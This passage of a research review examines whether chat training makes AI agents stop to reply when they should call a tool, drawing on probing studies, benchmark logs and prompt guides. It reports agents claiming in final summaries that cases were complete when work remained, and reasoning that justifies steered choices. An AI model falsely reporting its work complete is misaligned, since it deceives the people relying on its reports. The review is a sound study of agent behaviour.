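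The gap also occurs in both directions. Qwen3-8B called a calculator for problems that the probe classified as easy, and Llama-3.1-8B answered problems that the probe classified as hard. Ke and colleagues showed that the two errors can be treated separately. Their software steered a model away from calling only when one probe predicted a needless call, and toward calling only when another predicted a missed one. Across six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% of the prompts where no tool applied, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1% of the prompts that required one. Making a model more or less likely to call on every prompt would have reduced one error but increased the other. Turning on the reasoning mode had a similar effect, reducing needless calls but increasing missed ones.

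### When the model reasons first

Many current agents write out reasoning before they act, so their first token no longer settles the choice, but they may already lean toward a call or a reply before they start reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call benchmark of Ross and colleagues and on function-calling questions from BFCL. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would call a tool, with scores above 0.9 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

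Steering showed that this early state has some influence on the choice. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, adding the vector turned replies into calls in 21% to 79% of cases, and subtracting it turned calls into replies in 11% to 58%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices. The wide range suggests that reasoning sometimes preserves the early tendency and sometimes overrides it.

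When steering changed the model's choice, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark," but the only tool sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it can't play music. The steered model considers the same mismatch but reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. An agent's written reasons for stopping may likewise be unreliable evidence of why it stopped.

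### What base models already encode

All of these experiments on calling versus replying used instruction-tuned models. The best evidence about earlier training stages comes from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, but that paper studies which tool a model names rather than whether it calls one or replies. Its method averages a model's activations over example requests for each tool, then matches a new request to the closest average.

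On BFCL, four base models from the Gemma and Llama families wrote the right tool's name 2% to 10% of the time. Matching their activations to each tool's average identified the right tool for 61% to 82% of requests. Three tuned models wrote the right name 90% to 95% of the time, but matching worked no better on them than on the base models. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, swapping the averages between the base and tuned versions reduced accuracy only modestly. One reading is that the base model already connects requests with tools, and later training mainly teaches it to turn that connection into a call.

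There are two reasons for caution. First, a small text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the right tool 81% of the time, so the activations may reflect only the topic of the request. Second, not every base model is bad at writing calls. The base version of Qwen 3 4B named the right tool 58% of the time, and 80% when the researchers started the answer in the right format. Starting the answer this way did not help two Gemma base models.

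The paper does not establish which training stage builds the mechanism for using tools. Its steering experiments can't show whether a base model tends to reply rather than call a tool, because the prompt had already opened the tool call and the model only had to complete the tool's name.

### Why chat fine-tuning remains an open question

Finding a vector that controls the choice in a finished model does not show which stage of training produced that choice. Qwen3-8B's default toward calling may come from training on tool use, since the template that triggers it resembles the prompts in such training. The features that suppress calls could come from chat fine-tuning or from what the base model learned about words like "discuss," and the measurements could be the same in either case.

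The before-and-after comparison suggested for the Rufus-Air recipe could help distinguish these histories if researchers also recorded where the activation falls along the tool-call vector. If preference training creates reply bias, r should rise after that stage, and the activation for the same requests should shift away from calling.

Most of these measurements also cover only the first response to a single request, in open models far smaller than the strongest agents of late 2026. The customer-service test went further into a conversation, but Gong and colleagues measured one choice at a time and didn't check whether the agent finished its task. A model can start almost every task with a tool call and still stop too early after many tool results.

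## How often benchmark runs end in a reply

Benchmark records can show whether an agent keeps working until a long job is done, which measurements of single responses can't, because the harness logs how each run ended. In the 2026 benchmark that counts text-only endings most carefully, most models almost never ended a run that way. Early stops are common in other tests, but in many of them the agent made a tool call to declare the job finished.

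### One message, three scores

Benchmark designers have to decide what the harness does when an agent writes text without calling a tool. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ends the run at the first such message, without sending a reminder. The harness in MINT returns an error message and uses up one turn. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) describes a third arrangement, used in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation, and the final state of a database determines the score.

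Suppose a user asks an agent to rebook a missed train and authorizes it to pay. The agent finds the right connection, writes "There's a train at 14:10. Shall I book it?", and then books it correctly as soon as anything prompts it to continue.

| Rule | What happens to the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End the run (AGIBenchmark) | Nobody answers it | Failure |
| Send a reminder (MINT) | The harness returns an error and uses up a turn | Success, if enough turns remain |
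| Pass it to a simulated user (τ-bench) | The simulated customer says yes | Success at no cost |

The agent does the same thing each time, and its question is always a needless reply. The first rule resembles an unattended overnight job, and the third resembles a live chat with a customer. A high score under the third rule is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do under the first.

AGIBenchmark ends a run at the first text-only reply, so an agent also gets no credit for completing the task if it does all the work but then writes an ordinary summary instead of calling the required "finish" tool. In Codex, that summary would be the correct ending. The stricter rule does make text-only endings easy to count, since a successful run never has one.

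### AGIBenchmark: 165 runs that ended in text

Zhu and colleagues wrote 24 tasks, such as booking a rail trip, matching invoices to purchase orders and fixing a small software package. They tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, all in a compressed form that runs on a single computer. Each model attempted every task twice, once with full information from the start and once with a correction partway through. On the 12 tasks that involve changing something, such as making a booking, each model made two more attempts per task in which a key operation returned an unclear status. That makes 72 runs per model and 1,080 in all.

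Of these, 823 ended with a call to finish and 165 with a text-only reply. The other 92 ended for reasons such as repeated identical actions or an output limit. Four models accounted for 161 of the 165 text-only endings, and no other model had more than one. These four were also the weakest. The last column in the table gives the number of tasks completed with full information from the start.

| Model | Text-only endings | Failed tool calls | Other text | Tasks completed, of 24 |
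|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| North Mini Code 1.0 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| LFM2.5 8B | 29 | 3 | 26 | 0 |
| LFM2.5 24B | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Four models with one each | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 to 22 |
| Seven models with none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 22 |

The 67 failed tool calls were formatting errors, not evidence of reply bias. In 63 of them, the model wrote a call between tags that the server software didn't recognize, and often broke off partway through. The other four contained arguments for a tool but no tool name. Nemotron usually got the format right, and only 64 of its 277 replies (23%) failed this way. But the first failure ended the run, so 89% of its runs ended this way. Counting text-only endings without reading them would have made Nemotron seem the most prone to replying of the models tested.

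The remaining 98 runs, 9.1% of the total, ended in other text. North Mini Code and the two LFM2.5 models accounted for 94 of these, out of their 216 runs. The eleven models outside the weakest four accounted for the other four, out of 792 runs (0.5%).

Some of the 98 were final summaries, and Zhu and colleagues don't say how many left work undone. But we can get a minimum from the 310 runs in which agents received an unclear status, meaning that the tool's response didn't show whether an operation such as a booking had gone through. Agents had another tool that could check. In 235 of these runs, they neither checked successfully nor successfully repeated the operation, and 20 of the 235 ended in a text-only reply. At most three of those 20 can be failed calls, because Nemotron never got far enough to receive an unclear status. So at least 17 of the 98 were replies sent when a useful check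 was still available.

Reply bias may therefore account for between 17 and 98 of the 1,080 runs. Even the 17 clearest cases may have little to do with conversation, because in another 214 runs the agent also failed to verify its work but ended with a call to finish instead of a reply.

Gemma 4 E4B completed only three tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash only four, but neither ended a run in text, so low capability doesn't fully explain the text-only endings either. The two LFM2.5 models come from the same developer, so something in their shared training or format may be responsible. The text-only endings also don't explain why these two models scored so badly. LFM2.5 24B called finish in 55 of its 72 runs but reached the goal in only five.

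The 0.5% rate among the other eleven models is low for short jobs, but the risk could add up over long ones. The reference solutions take 10 to 18 tool calls. If these models took about 12 steps per run, four of 792 runs ending in text works out to roughly 0.04% per step. At that rate, about 19% of 500-step runs would end in text. This estimate is rough because it rests on four events and assumes the same risk at every step.

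### BABA-Bench: stopping with a tool call

Vasudevan and colleagues tested much stronger models on longer jobs. They built 47 simulated cases from real ones in which an advocate had helped a patient get care. In one, a patient needs a new walker. The agent has to find out who will pay, get a prescription and arrange delivery, and it needs the patient's consent before contacting most of the organizations involved. Fourteen frontier models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs of at most 150 actions each.

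The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called `finish` before completing the required work. Another 219 reached the action limit. The paper doesn't explain how the remaining runs, about 90, ended, and some could have ended in text-only replies.

The 744 runs are early stops, because the researchers had confirmed that every case had a safe route to completion. But they aren't needless replies, because finish is a tool that the agent uses to submit a handoff linking each claim to evidence. Talking to people is also an action in this benchmark, since the agent phones the patient or the insurer through tools. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already performed at least one operation, such as submitting an order or booking an appointment.

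The researchers also recorded what was left undone in the 834 incomplete runs that ended before reaching the action limit. In 330, the agent had only information left to obtain, such as confirmation that a delivery had arrived. In 146, it had only operations or forms left, and in 358 both kinds of work remained.

Many agents seem to have stopped because they didn't know how to continue. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 87 of its 141 runs incomplete, and in all 87 it stopped before reaching the action limit. When Vasudevan and colleagues put a verified route in the prompt, Gemini left only four runs incomplete, and Muse Spark 1.2's incomplete runs fell from 67 to three. A habit of stopping to talk should have persisted, because the model, tools and action limit were the same. But the route also showed the agents what remained to be done, so the experiment can't distinguish agents that were stuck from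 agents that wrongly believed they had finished.

Their final summaries suggest that the second problem was common. Reviewers judged that the models clearly claimed the case was complete in 717 summaries, 233 of which (32%) came from incomplete runs. The reviewers agreed only moderately in their initial labels, so these numbers are approximate. Claude Opus 5 was right 88% of the time when it claimed that a case was complete, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

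Another 34% of the summaries described both finished and unfinished work. These look more like a conversational habit of reporting progress and leaving the rest to someone else. If calling finish is the only proper way to hand work back, a model with that habit might call it too early instead of writing a text-only reply. BABA-Bench shows that text-only replies caused few of the incomplete runs, but it doesn't rule out that chat training contributed to the early finishes.

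Clear instructions didn't always prevent incomplete work. The brief for one case about a broken walker includes the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request." None of the 42 runs on that case reached every required outcome. The case is hard, with a verified route of 27 operations, so the agents may have understood the instruction but failed to work out the steps.

### AutoResearchEval: waiting for a user who isn't there

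The clearest examples of agents that stop to talk come from AutoResearchEval, the benchmark in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, where eight models each attempted 100 research tasks once. In one example, described earlier, qwen3.7-max ended its run by announcing that it was ready for the next instruction. Unclear instructions probably don't explain this, because the prompt required agents to work through six stages and write two files before stopping. Lack of time is even less likely, since the agent used about a minute of its four hours.

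In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results and asked what the user would like it to focus on next, although there was no user. The harness killed the job, and the run scored zero. According to the paper, the agent "misread the non-interactive batch harness as an interactive chat session." This is almost exactly what the reply-bias hypothesis predicts, but the diagnosis comes from reading a log, not from testing what caused the message.

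A third run looks similar but probably had a different cause. Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model in the background and ended its turn, relying on a scheduling tool that was supposed to wake it, but the container shut down first. Some harnesses do restart agents this way, so the agent was mistaken about its software rather than waiting for a person to reply.

The paper doesn't count conversational endings separately. It classifies the first run as "premature termination," the second as "environment interaction failure" and the third as "engineering delivery failure." The table shows how many of each model's 100 runs fell into the first two categories.

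| Model | Harness | Premature termination | Environment interaction failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | Codex | 44 | 30 |
| qwen3.7-max | Claude Code | 23 | 29 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Gemini CLI | 17 | 3 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Claude Code | 13 | 14 |
| minimax-m3 | Claude Code | 10 | 3 |
| glm-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 | 6 |
| opus-4.8 | Claude Code | 7 | 4 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | Claude Code | 6 | 7 |
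| All eight | | 129 of 800 | 96 of 800 |

Neither column measures reply bias. Premature termination covers any agent that gives up at the first difficulty, and the other category includes misread command output and failed changes to files. A run can also be counted in both. About 16% of runs stopped early, but the share of those that ended like the two qwen3.7-max examples is unknown. The researchers released all 800 runs, so someone could find out by reading the last message of each.

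The differences between models are more informative. Six of the eight ran in Claude Code, and their counts for premature termination ranged from 6 to 23, so the harness can't be the only cause. gpt-5-mini's count of 44 is harder to interpret because it was the only model run in Codex. An automated judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but the paper treats its labels as less reliable for the group of categories that includes premature termination.

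### Agents that don't stop

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that most agents keep searching when the results stop helping. A model with a general preference for replying should be quick to answer at that point. The researchers gave seven agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions, and questions that required combining two facts. In some runs, they replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. At each step, they asked the model whether the latest result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect the run.

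The models called 97% to 100% of the results from a failing source useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114 of the 284.

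Continuing to search wasn't clearly unreasonable, because the basic prompt didn't mention the action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore added both facts to the prompt. The smaller models then answered more often, but mostly on their last allowed action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models were responding to the deadline rather than to the evidence that the search tool had failed.

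To separate the two, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful).

Δ should be positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, and zero for one that stops after a fixed number of steps. For the four open models without help, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. It rose to between +0.33 and +0.37 when the harness made them answer after five useless results in a row.

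A small change to the prompt could also produce the opposite error. After the researchers told Qwen3-8B that it could answer from its own knowledge, it often answered before seeing a real search result. It did so on 55% of the questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures.

Agents in this experiment answered by calling finish, so it isn't direct evidence about text-only replies. It shows that agents can stop too late as well as too early, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did both. In BABA-Bench, at least 94 of its 122 incomplete runs ended before the action limit. In the search experiment, it kept going after five useless results on 283 of 284 questions. A fixed tendency to stop or to continue can't explain both results. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent working on a patient's case always has some progress to report, while an agent with a broken search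 tool has none.

### What endings can say about the cause

These records show that chat training doesn't inevitably make agents stop to reply. The four Gemma 4 models in AGIBenchmark are instruction-tuned, and only one of their 288 runs ended in a text-only reply. The models each completed between three and 22 tasks, so the low rate wasn't limited to capable models.

The records can't show why other models did stop, because none of these benchmarks includes a base model alongside its chat version, or one model before and after preference training. North Mini Code ends 53 runs in text and Gemma 4 31B ends none, but the two differ in chat data, tool-use data, capability and tool-call format, any of which could be responsible.

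How a run ends also doesn't fully measure r, the probability of a needless reply. Under τ-bench's rule, an agent could send ten needless replies in a run and still finish the job. Counting missed calls at every step of a conversation, separately from wrong calls, would reveal those replies. Ross and colleagues separated the two for the first step of a task, but a limited search found no recent multi-turn results that do the same.

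Saved runs could still help identify the cause. For each run that ended in text with work left to do, researchers could restore the history to the point just before the final message and tell the model to make the next tool call. If the model made a sensible call, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the stop. The same histories, without that instruction, would also make good test cases for the before-and-after comparison suggested for the Rufus-Air recipe.

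## Messages that need no answer

A direct way to test whether a model can leave a message unanswered is to send it messages that call for silence or for more work. Records of ordinary benchmark runs can't show this, because nearly every message in them deserves a response. If chat training has taught a model that every message calls for a reply, it should reply to the test messages too. Many models do talk too much in such tests, but some of them talk far less when researchers change how the software queries them or train them briefly on examples of silence.

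### Deciding whether to speak in a group chat

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stay silent at the right times in group conversations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16,000 conversations, each between two to six people and an AI participant. The AI speaks about twice per conversation, usually without being addressed. At every turn, the model under test reads the last eight messages and chooses whether to speak. Silence is the correct choice about 87% of the time.

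Before any training on this task, Qwen3-4B spoke at 89.7% of the moments that called for silence. Llama-3.3-70B did so at 74.9%, Llama-3.1-8B at 73.1%, GPT-4.1-mini at 43.5% and GPT-4o-mini at 25.7%. Qwen3-8B never spoke. A habit that chat training gives to every assistant can't easily explain such a large difference between two models from the same family.

These rates may also be a poor guide to how the models behave in real chats. The untrained models output a single character, "<" to speak or ">" to stay silent, instead of writing replies, so a model that favored one symbol would look talkative or silent for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

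Nama and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 173,000 examples, training only a small set of added weights in the open models. Afterward, the four open models with at least 4 billion parameters spoke out of turn 3.6% to 5.0% of the time, but they stayed silent about half the times they should have spoken. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. An ideal participant would send about 13 messages per 100 turns.

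| Llama-3.1-8B | Spoke when silence was right | Silent when speaking was right | Messages per 100 turns | Warranted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1% | 12.8% | 75 | 11 |
| Supervised training | 4.4% | 52.1% | 10 | 6 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 30 | 11 |
| Supervised training to write the message itself | 0.7% | 76.8% | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, the model had to write its contribution in words instead of outputting "<". All four open models became very quiet, interrupting less than 1% of the time but missing 74% to 79% of the moments when they should have spoken. One likely reason is that silence always begins with the same character, while a reply can begin with many different words. Suppose a model gives silence a probability of 40% and splits the other 60% evenly among ten possible opening words. If the software always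 takes the most probable token, the model stays silent, even though speaking was more likely overall.

The tendency to speak therefore seems easy to change, and the direction of the change depends largely on the mix of training examples. Models that trained mostly on silence became too quiet. For reinforcement learning, Nama and colleagues had to balance examples of speaking and staying silent, because batches in the natural proportions made the model silent at every turn. If agents are as easy to retrain as these models, reply bias should persist mainly where developers haven't trained against it.

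That last step is uncertain. The test conversations came from the same generator as the training conversations, so the improvement may not carry over to real ones. The models also had no tools, so their only alternative to speaking was to do nothing, whereas an agent has to keep working while it stays silent. Nama and colleagues blame the models' original talkativeness on training that assumes a response is always warranted, but they started from chat-tuned models and did not compare them with base models.

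### How polling adds to the talk

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) proposes an alternative to ordinary chat software that lets a model read a message and say nothing, or postpone the decision. The model still runs only when software queries it, and every query produces some output, which the software may discard. Systems that follow a live conversation or video often poll the model, querying it at regular intervals about whether to speak.

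Asking a model after every turn whether to speak can turn a small chance of speaking into a large one. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 35 real group chats to 15 models. The model had a useful message and decided after each turn whether to send it. A yes was final. People who had taken part in the chats had marked when they would have welcomed each message. The models sent 46.4% of the messages before anyone wanted them and 1.0% after everyone had stopped wanting them. Even a weak tendency to speak could explain the early messages. If the right moment is 20 turns away, a model with a 3% chance of a mistaken yes at each turn will speak too early 46% of the time.

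When people who hadn't been in the chats also decided live, they placed 39.7% of their messages too early. Most of the models' early messages may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Of their explanations for sending a message, 92.8% cited the content's relevance at that point, and only 0.14% explicitly considered waiting. Chat training might encourage this, because a chatbot with something relevant to say rarely has a reason to hold it back, but Wang and colleagues didn't test what caused the pattern.

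*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu et al., 2026) tests whether AI systems can watch a video and speak only when necessary. In one task, the user wants to know each time a traffic light turns green. For most of the chat models, the software shows recent frames once per second of video and asks for either "SPEAK" with a message or "WAIT". Both are text, so the model has to reply every time. The test shows only whether it picks the reply that the software treats as silence.

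For a video in which something does happen, the silence score is

100 × (1 − unwanted messages / required messages),

with a minimum of zero. If the light turns green four times, one unwanted message lowers the score to 75, and four lower it to zero. The table compares different ways of querying the same models. The Claude figures come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Model and method | Silence score | Timing score |
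|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, new prompt at each poll | 10.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with its earlier replies | 25.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3n, new prompt at each poll | 11.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma-3n, with its earlier replies | 54.7 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, new prompt at each poll | 17.6 | 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agent loop with media tools | 55.9 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agent loop with Claude Code tools | 55.5 | 70.7 |
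| Human volunteers | 74.7 | 63.5 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored badly mainly because it repeated itself. In the traffic-light video it sent 104 messages, of which four were the first responses to a green light, five were premature and 95 were repeats. Each poll began with a new prompt that contained no record of earlier replies, so nothing in the model's input showed that it had already reported the light. In 59% of the 69 videos where the event never happened, Qwen3-VL-8B stayed silent through every poll, so it did not treat every poll as requiring a reply.

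Keeping the earlier frames and replies in one conversation raised the silence scores of all six open models that Song and colleagues tested this way. If models talked too much mainly because they were in a chat, this more chat-like format should have lowered those scores. However, the prompt also reminded the models not to repeat themselves, which may explain part of the increase. Some of the extra silence was also a mistake. On counting tasks, Gemma-3n stopped after its first answer 44.1% of the time, up from 0.8%, and so missed later events.

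The agent loop roughly tripled Claude Sonnet 5's silence score, and the model sent about a quarter as many messages. Its weights were the same, so a difference in training can't explain the change. In the loop, Claude could inspect frames with tools before answering and see its earlier messages. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their agent comparisons change several components at once. The loop was also far too slow for live video, with a median of about 29 or 37 seconds per poll, depending on the tools. When the researchers replayed the runs at that speed, the timing score fell to 0.3.

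A different interface can produce the opposite problem. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) covers speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Two models, VoiceChat and MiniCPM-o 4.5, almost never started speaking while someone else was talking, and began mainly when the researchers inserted a silence. Yet under polling in InteractionBench, MiniCPM-o 4.5 sent an average of 3.4 repeated messages per event. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but MiniCPM-o 4.5 clearly doesn't have a single level of talkativeness.

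Llama-3.1-8B, which interrupted often before training in *When2Speak*, also behaved differently in other software. In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), it played 21 games of Mafia, a game of deception and voting, in a group chat with people. The software first prompted the model to choose only between sending a message and waiting. The prompt encouraged it to hold back if it had been posting more than its share, and to speak if it had been too quiet. It sent 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for human players. Because the software steered the model toward an average share of the messages, this is evidence that its talkativeness is adjustable, but not that it could judge for itself when to speak.

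### Agents that share a channel

Much of the evidence on agents that talk to each other comes from case reports, which describe striking events without establishing how common they are or what caused them. One comes from the AI Village, where several models work toward shared goals and talk in a group chat. According to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated a message about waiting for GPT-5, posting it 11 times in 17 minutes. It stopped when another agent asked what it could do instead of waiting. Later that week it stayed silent for more than 175 minutes, although it sometimes relapsed and announced that it was "waiting silently".

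Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. If it is right, the software probably allowed Gemini to wait without posting all along. One prompt from another agent interrupted the habit but did not completely remove it.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a controlled study of how agents respond to one another, reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale. As the responder, Grok sent 37,119 messages, 88.4% of which were exact duplicates. It kept posting idle status updates and almost never engaged with what the other agent wrote. A general tendency to produce text could explain this, but a tendency to treat messages as needing an answer could not, because Grok largely ignored the messages that might have deserved one.

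Loops of politeness look more like conversational habits. In *MARG* (2024), a group of agents reviews scientific papers under a leader's direction. Sometimes, after finishing the task, the leader thanked the others, they wrote "You're welcome", and the leader thanked them for responding. *From Text to Motion* (2023) describes GPT-4 agents that kept saying "good-bye" to each other until a person intervened. But agents can't end a conversation by saying goodbye if the software prompts them for another turn. MARG's software collected replies from all the other agents before it queried the leader again, so they had to reply to the thanks.

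Case reports can easily mislead. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents replied to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. A user had been intervening every few messages to make them write more, but this only came to light later, and the exchange had at first looked like an endless loop.

### Messages that arrive during a task

An agent that receives a message while it is working can answer and stop, carry on without comment, or answer and make its next tool call in the same output. Only answering and stopping would end a run in the Codex loop. A limited search found no study that reports how often agents do each.

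*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route, with a message from the user arriving about 60% of the way through. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When it added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% in matching runs without the message. So in many runs Claude must have acted on the message, whether or not it also replied. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message.

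The remaining failures aren't necessarily cases of reply bias, because Zou and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the task, not whether it stopped to talk. In one example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland. The unsuccessful agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. The agent keeps working, so its mistake is to use outdated information, not to reply when it should act.

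Automated messages are a better test of the bias toward replying than user messages, which usually deserve some response. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a simulated environment that adds notifications, such as those for new emails, to the agent's context at the start of each step. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent hands parts of a job to other agents and continues working while their results come in. It has to decide what each result changes and which checks to run again. The benchmark scores the handling of each result separately from the success of the whole task. Researchers could measure r, the probability of a needless reply, in either environment by counting text-only replies at steps where a new message arrives and a useful tool call is available.

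They would also need to vary the training, because the search found no comparison of base and chat-tuned models on messages that need no answer. The experiment proposed earlier gives a base model and its chat-tuned version identical agent tuning. It could fill this gap by then sending both models the same automated notice mid-task, while a useful tool call is available. If chat fine-tuning causes reply bias, the chat-tuned version should more often answer the notice with text and no tool call.

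## Prompts and software that keep agents working

Developers usually can't retrain the model behind an agent that stops too often, but they can change its prompt or the software that runs it. If adding one sentence to the prompt makes the agent finish the job, then it wasn't stopping because it couldn't do the work. That result doesn't show whether the sentence overrode a habit of stopping or resolved a doubt about whether to continue.

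### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, written for a model from April 2025, recommends three reminders for agent prompts. The first tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request. The second tells it to read files with its tools instead of guessing what they contain. The third, which is optional, asks it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI writes that the reminders took the model "from a chatbot-like state into a much more 'eager' agent". Together they raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by close to 20%.

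That comes close to a developer describing reply bias in its own model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.1 on a wide range of agent tasks, so some tendency to hand control back apparently remained after that training. But the guide also says the first reminder ensures the model understands it is entering a turn with many messages. GPT-4.1 served both chat users and agents, and without the reminder it may have had no way to tell whether it was chatting or working as an agent.

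OpenAI reports a combined gain of "close to 20%" for the three reminders and a separate figure only for planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%. We can't attribute the rest of the gain to the instruction to keep going, because the second reminder could raise the score by preventing wrong guesses, even if the model stopped just as often. It is also unclear whether "close to 20%" means percentage points or a relative increase. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1, the starting score was about 35% in the first case and 46% in the second. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs ended early with and without the reminders.

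OpenAI addresses early stops more directly in the longer prompt behind its best score. After announcing a tool call, the model must "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". OpenAI had presumably seen the model announce calls and then stop. In the sample output, the user's bug report is little more than "Typerror". The model replies that this is too vague, lists what it needs to know and sets out a plan, much as a chatbot would. But it also calls a tool to list the project's files, so the run continues.

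### Status updates and the "phase" label

A prompt can also cause early stops. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, which covers a later coding model, tells developers to remove all requests for an upfront plan, a preamble or status updates, because these can make the model stop abruptly before the work is complete. In the Codex loop, an update that arrives without a tool call ends the turn, so a model could stop early by following a prompt that asks for updates.

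Chat training might contribute to this. In ordinary chat data, an end-of-turn marker follows almost all assistant prose, so a model that has just written a paragraph to the user may be likely to end its turn there. If so, r, the probability of a needless reply, could be low until something prompts the model to address the user. OpenAI doesn't say why the stops happen, and the stopping rule alone could explain them.

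OpenAI's software fix is the "phase" label described earlier, which separates commentary from the final answer. If a developer's software rebuilds the conversation for each request, it has to send the earlier messages back with their labels. OpenAI warns that performance can get significantly worse without them. One likely reason is that an unlabeled history looks as if the assistant has already given its final answer several times.

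With the label in place, the same guide allows developers to request updates from GPT-5.3-Codex, and describes one every one to three steps. It doesn't reconcile this with the advice to remove such requests, but the simplest reading is that updates are safe only if the software handles the label correctly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* goes further and recommends a short update before the first tool call of any longer task. If the label is what made updates safe, much of the early stopping was a formatting problem. But the models changed at the same time, so the guides can't show how much the label contributed.

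The sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex also tells the model never to finish with only a plan, unless the user asked for one. Every run should end with a concrete edit, or with an explicit obstacle and a specific question. OpenAI suggests encouraging even more autonomy when testing the model, but notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Benchmark runs with such prompts may therefore show fewer questions than users see.

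### What OpenAI advises for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2, current in December 2026, still includes the instruction to keep going. As described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. One suggested prompt tells the model not to "stop after describing what you could do" or offer to do the work, unless it cannot proceed. It also tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. OpenAI adds that a higher reasoning effort setting can help the model persist through its final checks.

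Offers and proposals are polite in a chat, so these prompts are evidence that something like reply bias still occurs in one of the strongest current models, though not that it is common. OpenAI recommended reminders in all agent prompts for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-6.2 it suggests that developers try a prompt if they recognize the behavior in their own application. The problem may have become less widespread, but the wording of a guide is weak evidence of a trend.

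Some recent models have the opposite problem and act when they should report. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, wrote 12 scripted scenarios in which a model must report its progress at set points. In one, the model must move a meeting, report its progress, and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, seven models gave the correct report between 0% and 34.5% of the time. In much of the remainder, they either replied without the report or called the next tool instead. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced the omissions but had little effect on the tool calls. A strong general preference for replying should have made this instruction easy to follow.

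### Messages that send the agent back to work

The harness can also keep a job going after a text-only reply. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes this in Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. Normally its loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. In autopilot mode, which is for unattended work, the harness also checks whether the model has called a tool named `task_complete`. If it hasn't, the harness adds a user message that says the task isn't yet marked as complete and continues, "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing." The model then starts work again. The harness doesn't send this message in ordinary chat, because a user's question may not involve a task.

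This resembles the test suggested earlier for saved benchmark runs, in which researchers tell a stopped agent to make its next tool call. If the model responds to the automatic message with a sensible call, it was able to continue. If it immediately calls `task_complete`, it may have finished already or wrongly believe that it has. Logs from autopilot mode could show how often each happens, but GitHub's documentation gives no figures.

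Continue messages can also cause problems. Joshi lists a bug in which the code that continues a run skips the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit. The GitHub message also instructs the model to make decisions and keep working if it has open questions, rather than mark the task complete. This instruction prevents necessary questions as well as needless ones.

### Deciding when the work is done

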